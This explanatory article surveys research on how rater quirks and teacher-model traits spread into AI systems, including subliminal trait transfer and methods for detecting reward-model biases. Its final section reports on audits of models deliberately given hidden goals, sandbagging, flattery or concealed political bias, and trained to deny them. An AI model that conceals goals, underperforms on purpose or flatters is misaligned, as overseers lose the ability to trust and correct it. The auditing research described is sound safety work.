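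OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

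Prompted partly by this case, Zhao and colleagues tested when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned two small language models on four habits, including using the word "goblin", under 15 different system prompts. The habits usually spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default. One model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% of answers with others.

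Training with a more distinctive prompt could confine the habit to that prompt. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others. But the habit largely spread to other prompts if the model had already learned to mention goblins without any system prompt. In a test averaged over three prompts, this earlier training reduced the gap from 63.5 points to 4.8. That may help explain why goblins persisted in OpenAI's models once they had entered the general training examples. The comparison is loose, because the researchers trained small models directly on goblin-filled answers, whereas OpenAI's habit began with a reward.

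The harm to users was trivial. OpenAI remarked that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and the main consequences were some inappropriate metaphors and the time staff spent investigating. The same process could spread a more serious habit, such as overstating how certain a medical answer is. That habit would also be harder to notice, because a strange word is unusually easy to search for.

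OpenAI has not said how the Nerdy reward assigned scores or whose taste it reflected, so the case does not show that the quirk began with one person. It is still good evidence that a quirk in one reward can spread through several models.

### Can a model pass on a trait that its data don't mention?

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers sometimes does better than if it had learned directly from the original data, because the teacher can smooth out random errors in those data. Psychologists found a similar benefit when they replaced judges with models of those judges. Both methods can also preserve systematic errors, and *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student can inherit its teacher's however much data it gets.

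Developers can filter out goblins because they are visible in the text. But some traits appear to pass from a teacher model to a student model even through text unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, a teacher with a trait such as a fondness for owls wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any reference to the trait and trained a student on the numbers. The student then also preferred owls.

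The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through math problems. It happened only if the teacher and student were built on the same language model or on ones that behaved alike, which suggests that only a similar model can learn from the signal in the numbers.

Ordinary prose can also carry the signal. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the paraphrases increased its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a person checking the content would have had no reason to suspect it.

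*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises a strong objection. LoRA is a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed between models only when the add-on was a suitable size, and that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

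These results make it unlikely that every quirk of a teacher reliably reaches its students through unrelated data, but they don't rule out the effect in commercial models. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

The amount of data may matter too. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait became easier to detect in the student as the number of unrelated examples grew. Transfer was noisier between different model families. Companies train on far more generated text than most experiments use, so an effect that looks weak in a small test could be stronger in practice.

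A preference for owls or wolves is as trivial as the goblin quirk, and Nature Asia notes that the researchers regard the simplicity of such traits as a limitation. However, some of the teacher models in the *Nature* experiments had broadly harmful behaviour, and their student models acquired it too. This would be a serious problem in a product, because filtering the data for harmful content would not prevent it.

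Even hidden traits may leave some trace in the data. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers to compare a suspect dataset's answers with clean answers, then checked which topic the difference most resembled. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when the researchers knew which teacher model had written the data, and 0.46 when they did not.

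## How can one person's quirks be found in the training data?

A developer who finds a quirk in the training data can remove it before a model learns it. The methods for finding quirks differ mainly in the records they require. The most direct method requires several people's judgments of the same cases and a record of who made each one. Other methods need fewer records but provide less information about where a quirk came from.

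### Splitting up the disagreement

The insurer's noise audit compared different underwriters' prices for the same cases. If the same people also judge some cases again later, an auditor can separate the causes of their disagreement. In this invented example, three raters score four chatbot answers out of 10, then score them again two weeks later without seeing their earlier scores.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
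|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, plain text | 5, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 4, then 4 |
| Travel, plain text | 5, then 7 | 5, then 5 | 6, then 6 |
| Cooking, bullet points | 6, then 4 | 4, then 4 | 7, then 7 |
| Gardening, bullet points | 6, then 8 | 6, then 6 | 9, then 9 |

Rater 1's scores change by 2 points between sessions, which is occasion noise. Rater 2 is perfectly consistent but strict, scoring every answer 1 point below Rater 1's average for it. Rater 3 is also consistent, but scores plain answers half a point above the other two raters' average and bulleted answers 2.5 points above it, so Rater 3 gives about 2 extra points for bullet points. The rest of the variation comes from the answers, whose averages range from 3.7 for tax to 7.3 for gardening.

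Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = quality of the answer + rater's general leniency + rater's taste for this kind of answer + effect of the day

If raters compare two answers instead of scoring each one, their leniency cancels out, because a strict rater would mark both answers down. A rater's taste and the day they do the rating still affect which answer they prefer.

Scores cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share, and neither could the votes on bullet points. If all three raters overrated bulleted answers by 3 points, the table would look the same as if those answers were 3 points better. The method finds people who differ from the group, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong. An expert who alone notices a factual mistake would stand out just as Rater 3 does.

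According to Coyne, OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT who agreed with its researchers. Choosing raters this way can make the problem worse, because they are more likely to share any odd taste the researchers have. Comparing the raters with each other will not expose a bias they share.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split up real disagreement in this way. For 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later they reviewed the whole group's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error. On their scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds.

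Expressed as error rates, those figures mean that a typical annotator had about an 18% chance of making an error on a typical item in a typical round. An item one standard deviation harder than average raised that chance to about 32%, while an annotator one standard deviation more prone to error raised it to only about 23%. But when errors were measured against each annotator's own later verdict, differences between items almost vanished and the standard deviation between annotators rose to 1.19. How much disagreement comes from annotators therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error. With only four annotators, both estimates are rough.

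Missing labels can look like disagreement. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) examined emotion labels that three assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant named a main emotion for only 184 of them. Treating the blanks as judgments that the passages contained no emotion would make this assistant look far more eccentric than the evidence supports.

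Öhman and colleagues also used a larger dataset with an ID for each of its 82 raters. The IDs let them distinguish raters who ticked many emotions from raters who distinguished between two particular emotions in an unusual way. If a dataset keeps only the share of votes for each label, a developer can still see that a case divided the raters, but not whether the same person dissented every time.

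When preference data lack rater IDs, researchers can often still get the time of each judgment, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. These times might show that raters' choices change late in a shift, but not that one rater has a fixed habit. Earnest's underwriters did not routinely record their overrides, so Earnest lacked even the list of decisions needed to start such a check.

When rater IDs are missing, one person's quirks can still be partly traced if raters score the parts of a case as well as the whole. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall score. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimated the reviewers' common rule for turning the three ratings into one score. They assumed only that a better rating on one part never lowers the overall score. They then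 looked for reviews whose overall score did not fit the reviewer's own ratings.

Correcting those departures would have changed nearly 16% of decisions in 2026, under a simplified model of how the conference accepts papers. The method needs only one review at a time, so it works even if nobody knows who wrote the review. It would miss a reviewer who underrates the soundness of every paper in some field, because the reviewer's overall scores would still be consistent with their ratings.

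### Leaving one rater out

A quirk in the data matters only if the model learns it. The most direct test is to remove one rater's data, train the model again and compare the two models' decisions. If the bank did this with officer 17's files and nothing changed, his colleagues' labels must have outweighed his. If he had labelled every seasonal worker at the mountain branch, the new model would have no examples of seasonal workers and would have to assess them by their resemblance to other applicants. Many of its decisions might then change, which would show that the original model depended on his labels, but not that they were wrong.

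Training also involves chance, so two models can differ even when their data are the same. The bank should therefore compare the effect of removing officer 17's files with the effect of removing the same number of files at random. It would have to retrain the model for each officer it wanted to test, which takes little computation for a loan formula but a lot for a large language model. The test can also miss a quirk that two officers share, because the model may still learn it from the other officer's files.

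Geva, Goldberg and Berant ran an early version of this test in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). They studied three datasets for testing language understanding, all written by paid workers. A few workers wrote most of each dataset, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, and ran three kinds of check.

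The researchers first gave the model each worker's ID along with the question. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on the largest dataset, so knowing who wrote a question helped predict its answer. The gain on the third dataset was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers then asked the model to identify the worker from the text alone. It recognised the five most prolific workers in one dataset well, scoring 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but did poorly on the largest dataset, where the work was spread more evenly.

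Finally, they tested the model on examples from workers who had contributed none of its training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five workers, and accuracy on those workers' questions was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on randomly chosen questions. Results on the other datasets were mixed.

To check whether the held-out workers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out each of the busiest workers in turn, then moved a small part of that person's examples into the training data. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the rest of the person's examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. A few more examples should have made little difference if the questions were inherently hard, so the model had apparently been learning how particular people wrote.

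Raters are harder to identify from preference data, because most of them choose between answers written by someone else, usually a language model. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Reliably telling 100 equally busy raters apart takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so it requires at least seven choices on the same pairs. In practice it would take many more, because most raters agree on most pairs. Testing whether a rater's ID helps predict that rater's choices is therefore more useful.

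Developers can also leave out a group of raters and see how the labels change, without training a model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who were least consistent with themselves. This reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would reverse some close votes, so the 18.6% is not all due to inconsistency. The shift in the average is more worrying, because those raters would be less likely to move it so far if their answers were purely random.

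Filtering out inconsistent raters can leave the most consistent quirks in place. In the example with three raters, it would remove Rater 1, whose scores vary from day to day, and keep Rater 3, who overrates bullet points every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer also meant "emotionally supportive", will pass any test of consistency. To find such a rater, the developer must either ask several questions about the same quality and record who answered them, or ask raters how they understood the instructions.

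None of these tests can single out a rater if the data contain no rater IDs. The developer could instead leave out one week's work or one topic, but that would expose a personal quirk only if one person had done most of the work left out.

### Describing preferences nobody thought to look for

So far the examples have involved a known suspect, such as bullet points or seasonal work. In October 2025 Movva and colleagues released a method that searches preference data for patterns without being told what to look for. It does not need rater IDs. It has three steps:

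1. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for each pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the description doesn't match it.
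3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The first two steps do not use the raters' choices, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to rate. They show which preferences the data could contain. If no pair has one answer that ends with a proverb and one that doesn't, raters cannot show a preference for proverb endings, and a reward model cannot learn that preference from their choices.

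Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. In predicting raters' choices, the described features achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. They achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the original lists of numbers. The features therefore capture most, but not all, of what the reward model learns about raters' choices.

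The descriptions also matched many of the reasons that raters gave. In one dataset, some raters had written explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. At least one of a pair's active features matched the rater's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for inactive features.

Raters in the two datasets had opposite attitudes to refusals. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2022 data, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix datasets like these, so a reward model may learn a compromise that neither group of raters wanted.

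This method can reveal a preference that raters share, which comparing raters with each other cannot do, but a person still has to decide whether the preference is a bias. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the pairs of answers, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to sustainability seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still apply the penalty to questions where sustainability matters.

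Community Alignment records rater IDs, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate a separate weight for each rater. Raters differed most over paragraphs and bulleted lists. Paragraphs were the least popular feature overall, yet an estimated 18% of raters preferred them. Learning this preference from up to 16 of a rater's conversations made the rater's other choices slightly easier to predict. Without IDs, the method would have detected a general dislike of paragraphs but missed the minority who like them.

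To show that the descriptions are useful, the researchers tried to repair the LMArena data. They found the pairs in which the feature for refusals was strongest, reversed the voters' choice in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas. The final score is still low, but the gain is large for so few changes. The repair replaced the voters' judgment with the researchers' own view that refusing was the better answer.

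This method could easily miss a rare quirk. The network has only 32 features to describe a whole dataset, so it is unlikely to use one for a habit that affects a few pairs in a thousand. The least common feature that Movva and colleagues highlight still appears in 4% of its dataset. If a dataset has no rater IDs, a strong preference among a few raters who label many pairs can also look the same as a mild preference among most raters.

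### Turning choices into written principles

Constitutional AI uses written principles to choose between answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from raters' choices to a list of principles. A language model reads each pair of answers and suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the data, and the software keeps the rules that best reproduce the raters' choices.

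Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human preferences, so that the answer most people disliked counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time using its own judgment and 66% of the time when it followed principles extracted from the reversed data. The principles had therefore captured a preference contrary to the model's own. They were still an incomplete summary, and the researchers point out that a different list might explain the same choices equally well.

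By default, the software drops any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data, to avoid rules that are too specific to be useful. That would remove a rule about seasonal workers, who made up 1% of the bank's applicants. Lowering the threshold would help a developer find one person's quirks, but it would probably also produce many more false leads. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison of the two methods, theirs found over 1.5 times as many statistically reliable preferences. It also found the dislike of refusals on LMArena, which the written principles had missed.

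If the people who made the choices are available, a developer can show them the inferred principles and ask for corrections. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with about 450 people who chose between responses to moral dilemmas and about as many who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about them, for example that they love emotional films, and could remove or change it.

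| What participants could do | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Change its strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Participants preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every case, even the one where the corrections had not improved predictions. So when a rater says a principle sounds right, that is weak evidence that it explains their choices. The method also requires a record of which choices came from the same person, though a random code works as well as a name. Without IDs, the software can't infer any individual's principles, and there is nobody to ask about them.

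### Tracing a decision back to its examples

Developers sometimes notice a strange decision and want to know which training examples caused it. The exact method is to remove one example, retrain the model, see whether the decision changes, and repeat this for every example. With 100,000 examples, that means training 100,000 models.

Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

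influence of example *i* = −*g*_test · *H*⁻¹ *g*_i

Here *g*_i lists how the model's error on example *i* would change if each weight increased slightly, and *g*_test does the same for the decision under investigation. *H* describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. In a model with only two weights, ignoring *H*, if *g*_test is (1, 2) and *g*_i is (0.5, 1), the influence is −2.5, so counting the example more heavily in training would reduce the error in the decision under investigation. If *g*_i is (0.5, −1) instead, the influence is +1.5, and counting the example more heavily would increase that error.

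*H* has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. Practical methods use approximations. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) compressed the list for each example to less than a five-hundredth of its original size. Processing 100,000 preference pairs took 11.1 hours, after which the influence calculation took about a minute and a half.

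One study looked for raters who favour long answers. It collected pairs in which the better answer was also short, then searched for training examples that made a reward model worse at judging those pairs. In Anthropic's data, reviewers found that 47 of the 100 examples that most harmed the model's judgment had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 random examples.

Because the method compares the training data with an outside standard, it can find a bias that all the raters share. But if the team that assembles the standard has a quirk of its own, the method will flag the raters who don't share it. The standard can be small, since 50 pairs were enough in one test, but it has to resemble the training data. Detection became much less accurate when Min and colleagues took the standard from a different dataset.

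Other experiments suggest caution about blaming any single example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern from a body of training text. They trained small language models with and without these sentences to confirm where the models had learned the fact or pattern, then checked whether influence methods identified the same sentences. The top-ranked examples were usually relevant in some way, but many did not contain the fact or pattern.

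Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of tracing a model's output to its training data. Some relied on calculations like the one above, and others on similar wording or meaning. Different kinds of methods agreed little about which examples mattered, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Two developers investigating the same decision with different methods could therefore blame different examples, and perhaps different raters.

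Sindlinger and colleagues add that even the exact calculation gives results that vary with the randomness of training, and that removing one example at a time can miss the effect of a group. Missing group effects is a serious weakness when looking for a personal quirk, which may be spread over hundreds of labels that each have little effect. A developer with rater IDs can add up the influence of each person's labels, then remove the worst-scoring rater's labels and retrain the model to check. Without IDs, the developer can't tell whether one person or fifty people labelled the suspicious examples.

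## How can an encoded error be found in a finished model?

An error can get past every check on the training data, and many organisations use models whose training data they never see. They can still test the finished model. The obvious method, having someone review randomly chosen decisions, works badly for rare errors.

If a model makes mistakes only on a group of people who account for 0.1% of cases, a random sample needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. One odd decision rarely reveals a pattern, and a 95% chance of including at least five requires about 9,200 cases. The reviewer must also recognise the error. Someone who spots it half the time needs about 6,000 cases for a 95% chance of noticing it at least once.

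Recognising an error can be the harder part. A refusal of a seasonal worker looks like any other refusal, and a reviewer who distrusts seasonal work as much as officer 17 does will agree with it. Even if a random sample of 3,000 decisions contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which is 1,000 people a year at a bank with a million applicants a year.

Investigators usually do better by choosing where to look. Bommasani and colleagues sorted pymetrics's recommendations by position and replayed applicants' game results through other models. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every possible one-token answer. OpenAI traced the source of its models' references to goblins by comparing the rewards for answers with and without the word. Anyone who can use a finished model can also test it on any number of invented cases, which is hard to do with a human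 judge.

### Changing one feature at a time

The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup's age rule by changing her date of birth had made a counterfactual pair. The bank could do the same on a larger scale by taking 100 approved files, changing each applicant's occupation to seasonal work and running the model again. A model of officer 17 would reverse all 100 decisions. The test works even if seasonal workers are rare, because the bank creates the cases itself, but someone must first suspect that seasonal work matters.

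Someone must also decide whether demographic information ought to affect the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes about 2,500 pairs of prompts, each labelled for whether its demographic information affects what a correct answer requires. For example, a user's sex should not change the advice on mending a tap, but it may change the advice on a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy.

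Changing one feature at a time is harder in free text than in a form. A language model that adds bullet points to an answer may also fix a typo or drop a sentence, and a reward model might respond to those changes instead of the bullet points.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this problem in a study of five features common in AI-written text: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original, so any incidental habits of the rewriting model should affect both versions about equally.

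Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then calculated two figures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the exaggerated feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently.

A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them. Suppose that in ten pairs, people prefer the exaggerated version only in the first five and the model prefers it only in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so the miscalibration is 100%.

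Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. The models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The language models chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

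The 89.5% skew toward structured answers was the least troubling of these results, though it looks like the worst. People also usually preferred the structured answer, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. A model's preference for a feature is therefore not an error in itself.

To find out where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, yet jargon was one of the two features on which the reward models disagreed most with people. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the reward models' choices. This fits the idea that reward models exaggerate slight imbalances in their data,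 although a correlation can't establish the cause.

The researchers then tried to train the preferences away. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. This gave the reward models many examples in which the answer with the feature lost.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration after retraining |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
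| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Average | −6.9 points (from 39.4% to 32.5%) |

Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The new examples pushed the reward models further from human preferences on structure and sycophancy because, before retraining, the models already chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. With only 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes could be partly due to chance.

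Corrections for length have overshot in leading reward models too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, where correctness is not a matter of taste. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, then between the same wrong answer and a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the correct answer's average length from 171 words to 477. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often. A developer who checked only whether these models favoured long answers would have missed the new bias against them.

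Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalise answers that express uncertainty. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Finding features that nobody suspected

Software can also suggest which biases to test for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, 2026) gave a language model sets of answers with their reward scores and had it suggest features that the high-scoring answers shared. They then tested each suggestion with counterfactual pairs. They counted a feature as a bias if the reward model tended to prefer it and a stronger AI judge tended to reject it. The language model then proposed variations on the most promising features, and they repeated the process.

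For one leading reward model, the search produced 17 candidates, and 10 held up on new prompts. A preference for three spaces between words surprised the researchers most, and the search reached it almost by accident. One of the original answers contained a typo, so the language model first suggested typos, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model lowered its scores for typos and repeated words but raised them for extra spaces. In a follow-up test, it also favoured answers that gave details about events that never happened.

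This search needs only the reward model's inputs and scores, so an outside auditor could run it. It covers only the topics that someone lists, so it can miss a preference confined to an unlisted topic. The same reward model, for example, favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts. The search would also miss any bias that the AI judge shares. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar search for biases in AI judges, which uses the judges' explanations of their own mistakes to identify further biases to test for.

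Plausible explanations often turn out to be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to explain a reward model's choices and tested each explanation in two ways. If an explanation is right, adding the feature it describes to the losing answer should raise that answer's score, and removing the feature from the winning answer should lower the winning answer's score. Even after the small models were trained on the results of such tests, their explanations passed both tests only 38% to 48% of the time.

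He and colleagues also retrained reward models to counter the biases they found. One model's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases. Any claim that a targeted repair worked needs a comparison with ordinary retraining.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) summarises whole reward models as written marking guides. The researchers trained a language model to write guides that would lead an AI judge to make the same choices as the reward model. One reward model had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and another from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first model's guide gave credit for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" and for accepting the user's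 premise, while the second's penalised invented details.

This comparison suggests which group of raters a preference came from, without anyone reading millions of ratings. But the two groups saw different prompts and answers, so taste may not explain all of the difference. Guides for the first group matched the reward model's choices about 76% of the time, so a rare quirk could easily be among the choices they got wrong.

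### Would an equally accurate model have decided differently?

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when several models are equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently. To look for it, a developer retrains the model many times, each time with a different random seed, sample of data or group of raters. The developer keeps the versions that are about as accurate as the best one and finds the people whose outcome differs between them.

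Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure this for each person with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = the smaller of (models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

If 150 of 200 models approve an applicant and 50 refuse, the ratio is 0.25. It peaks at 0.5, when the models split evenly. The researchers argue that reporting such ratios would help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to document how accurate high-risk systems are for specific persons.

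In finding conflict between models, what the developer varies matters more than the number of models. In a test on artificial data, half of the cases were true toss-ups. Retraining 10,000 models on the same data with varied settings missed much of the conflict, while training 200 models on different random samples of the data found most of it. Varying the data also usually revealed more conflict in real datasets, including credit records.

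Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on records of American defendants and whether they reoffended. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. About 48% of people received a different prediction from at least one of the trees. An exhaustive search of more than 2 million trees raised this only to 52%.

A prediction counts toward these figures if even one model in 500 disagrees, so they do not mean that half of the predictions were coin tosses. If the bank trained a separate model on each of its hundred officers, every applicant would face some conflict, but each conflict ratio would be only 0.01. The result also depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up. In some other experiments, the researchers accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best, a wide margin that allows more disagreement.

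The predictions of similarly accurate models can also conflict much less. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied models that predict reoffending among prison inmates. The predictions of similarly accurate models matched far more often than in the theoretical worst case, even when the models weighted the facts differently. Because the amount of conflict varies, a developer has to measure it for each system.

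A flip shows that the decision was arbitrary, meaning that overall accuracy gave no reason to choose the model that made it, but it does not show which answer was right. When 60 of the bank's hundred officers misjudged newcomers, modeling each officer separately would have given newcomers a conflict ratio of 0.40, and the majority of the models would have been wrong.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that models also sometimes agree on a wrong prediction because they share a systematic bias. If the bank retrained its model 500 times on officer 17's files alone, all 500 versions would refuse seasonal workers, so the conflict ratio would be zero. Only a version trained on other officers' decisions would expose the problem.

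Models that make identical predictions may rely on different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction for every case in a dataset, although gender influenced one model's decisions and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. If retraining replaced one model with the other, none of these predictions would change, but testing a pair of applications that differ only in gender might reveal its influence.

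### Can auditors find a flaw that someone planted?

When a test finds errors in a real model, nobody knows how many others it missed. A blind audit avoids this problem because one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and a second team, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, three of four teams found a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the reward. Later that year, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) described a search for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them. The study could not estimate a detection rate because it had only ten models and one searching team, which could not repeat the search once it knew the answer. The researchers tried several promising tools only after the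 audit, when everyone knew which models were deliberately doing badly.

Sheshadri and colleagues made audits repeatable by having an AI agent do the search. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama by planting each of 14 behaviours with four combinations of training methods. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

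| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a second AI | Control over the input format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a second AI | Control over the input format | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a second AI | Control over the input format | 51.6% |
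| Reading conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Chat | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | The model's internals | 22.3% |

Without the second AI's varied prompts, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often failed to use them. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then had a suspicion it could test by claiming to work at different companies.

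On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that used access to a model's internals raised the average success rate only modestly, from 40.2% to 46.9%. The honesty adjustment hurt the audits because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time on these false leads.

How a flaw entered the model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of flaws in the easiest group, where the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% in the hardest group, where the models had learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against disclosing it. Encoded judgments usually enter a model through examples and ratings, which are closer to demonstrations, but nobody trains a loan model to conceal officer 17's habit. The agent also knew that every model had a flaw, so the success rates do not measure how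 often it would report a flaw in a sound model.

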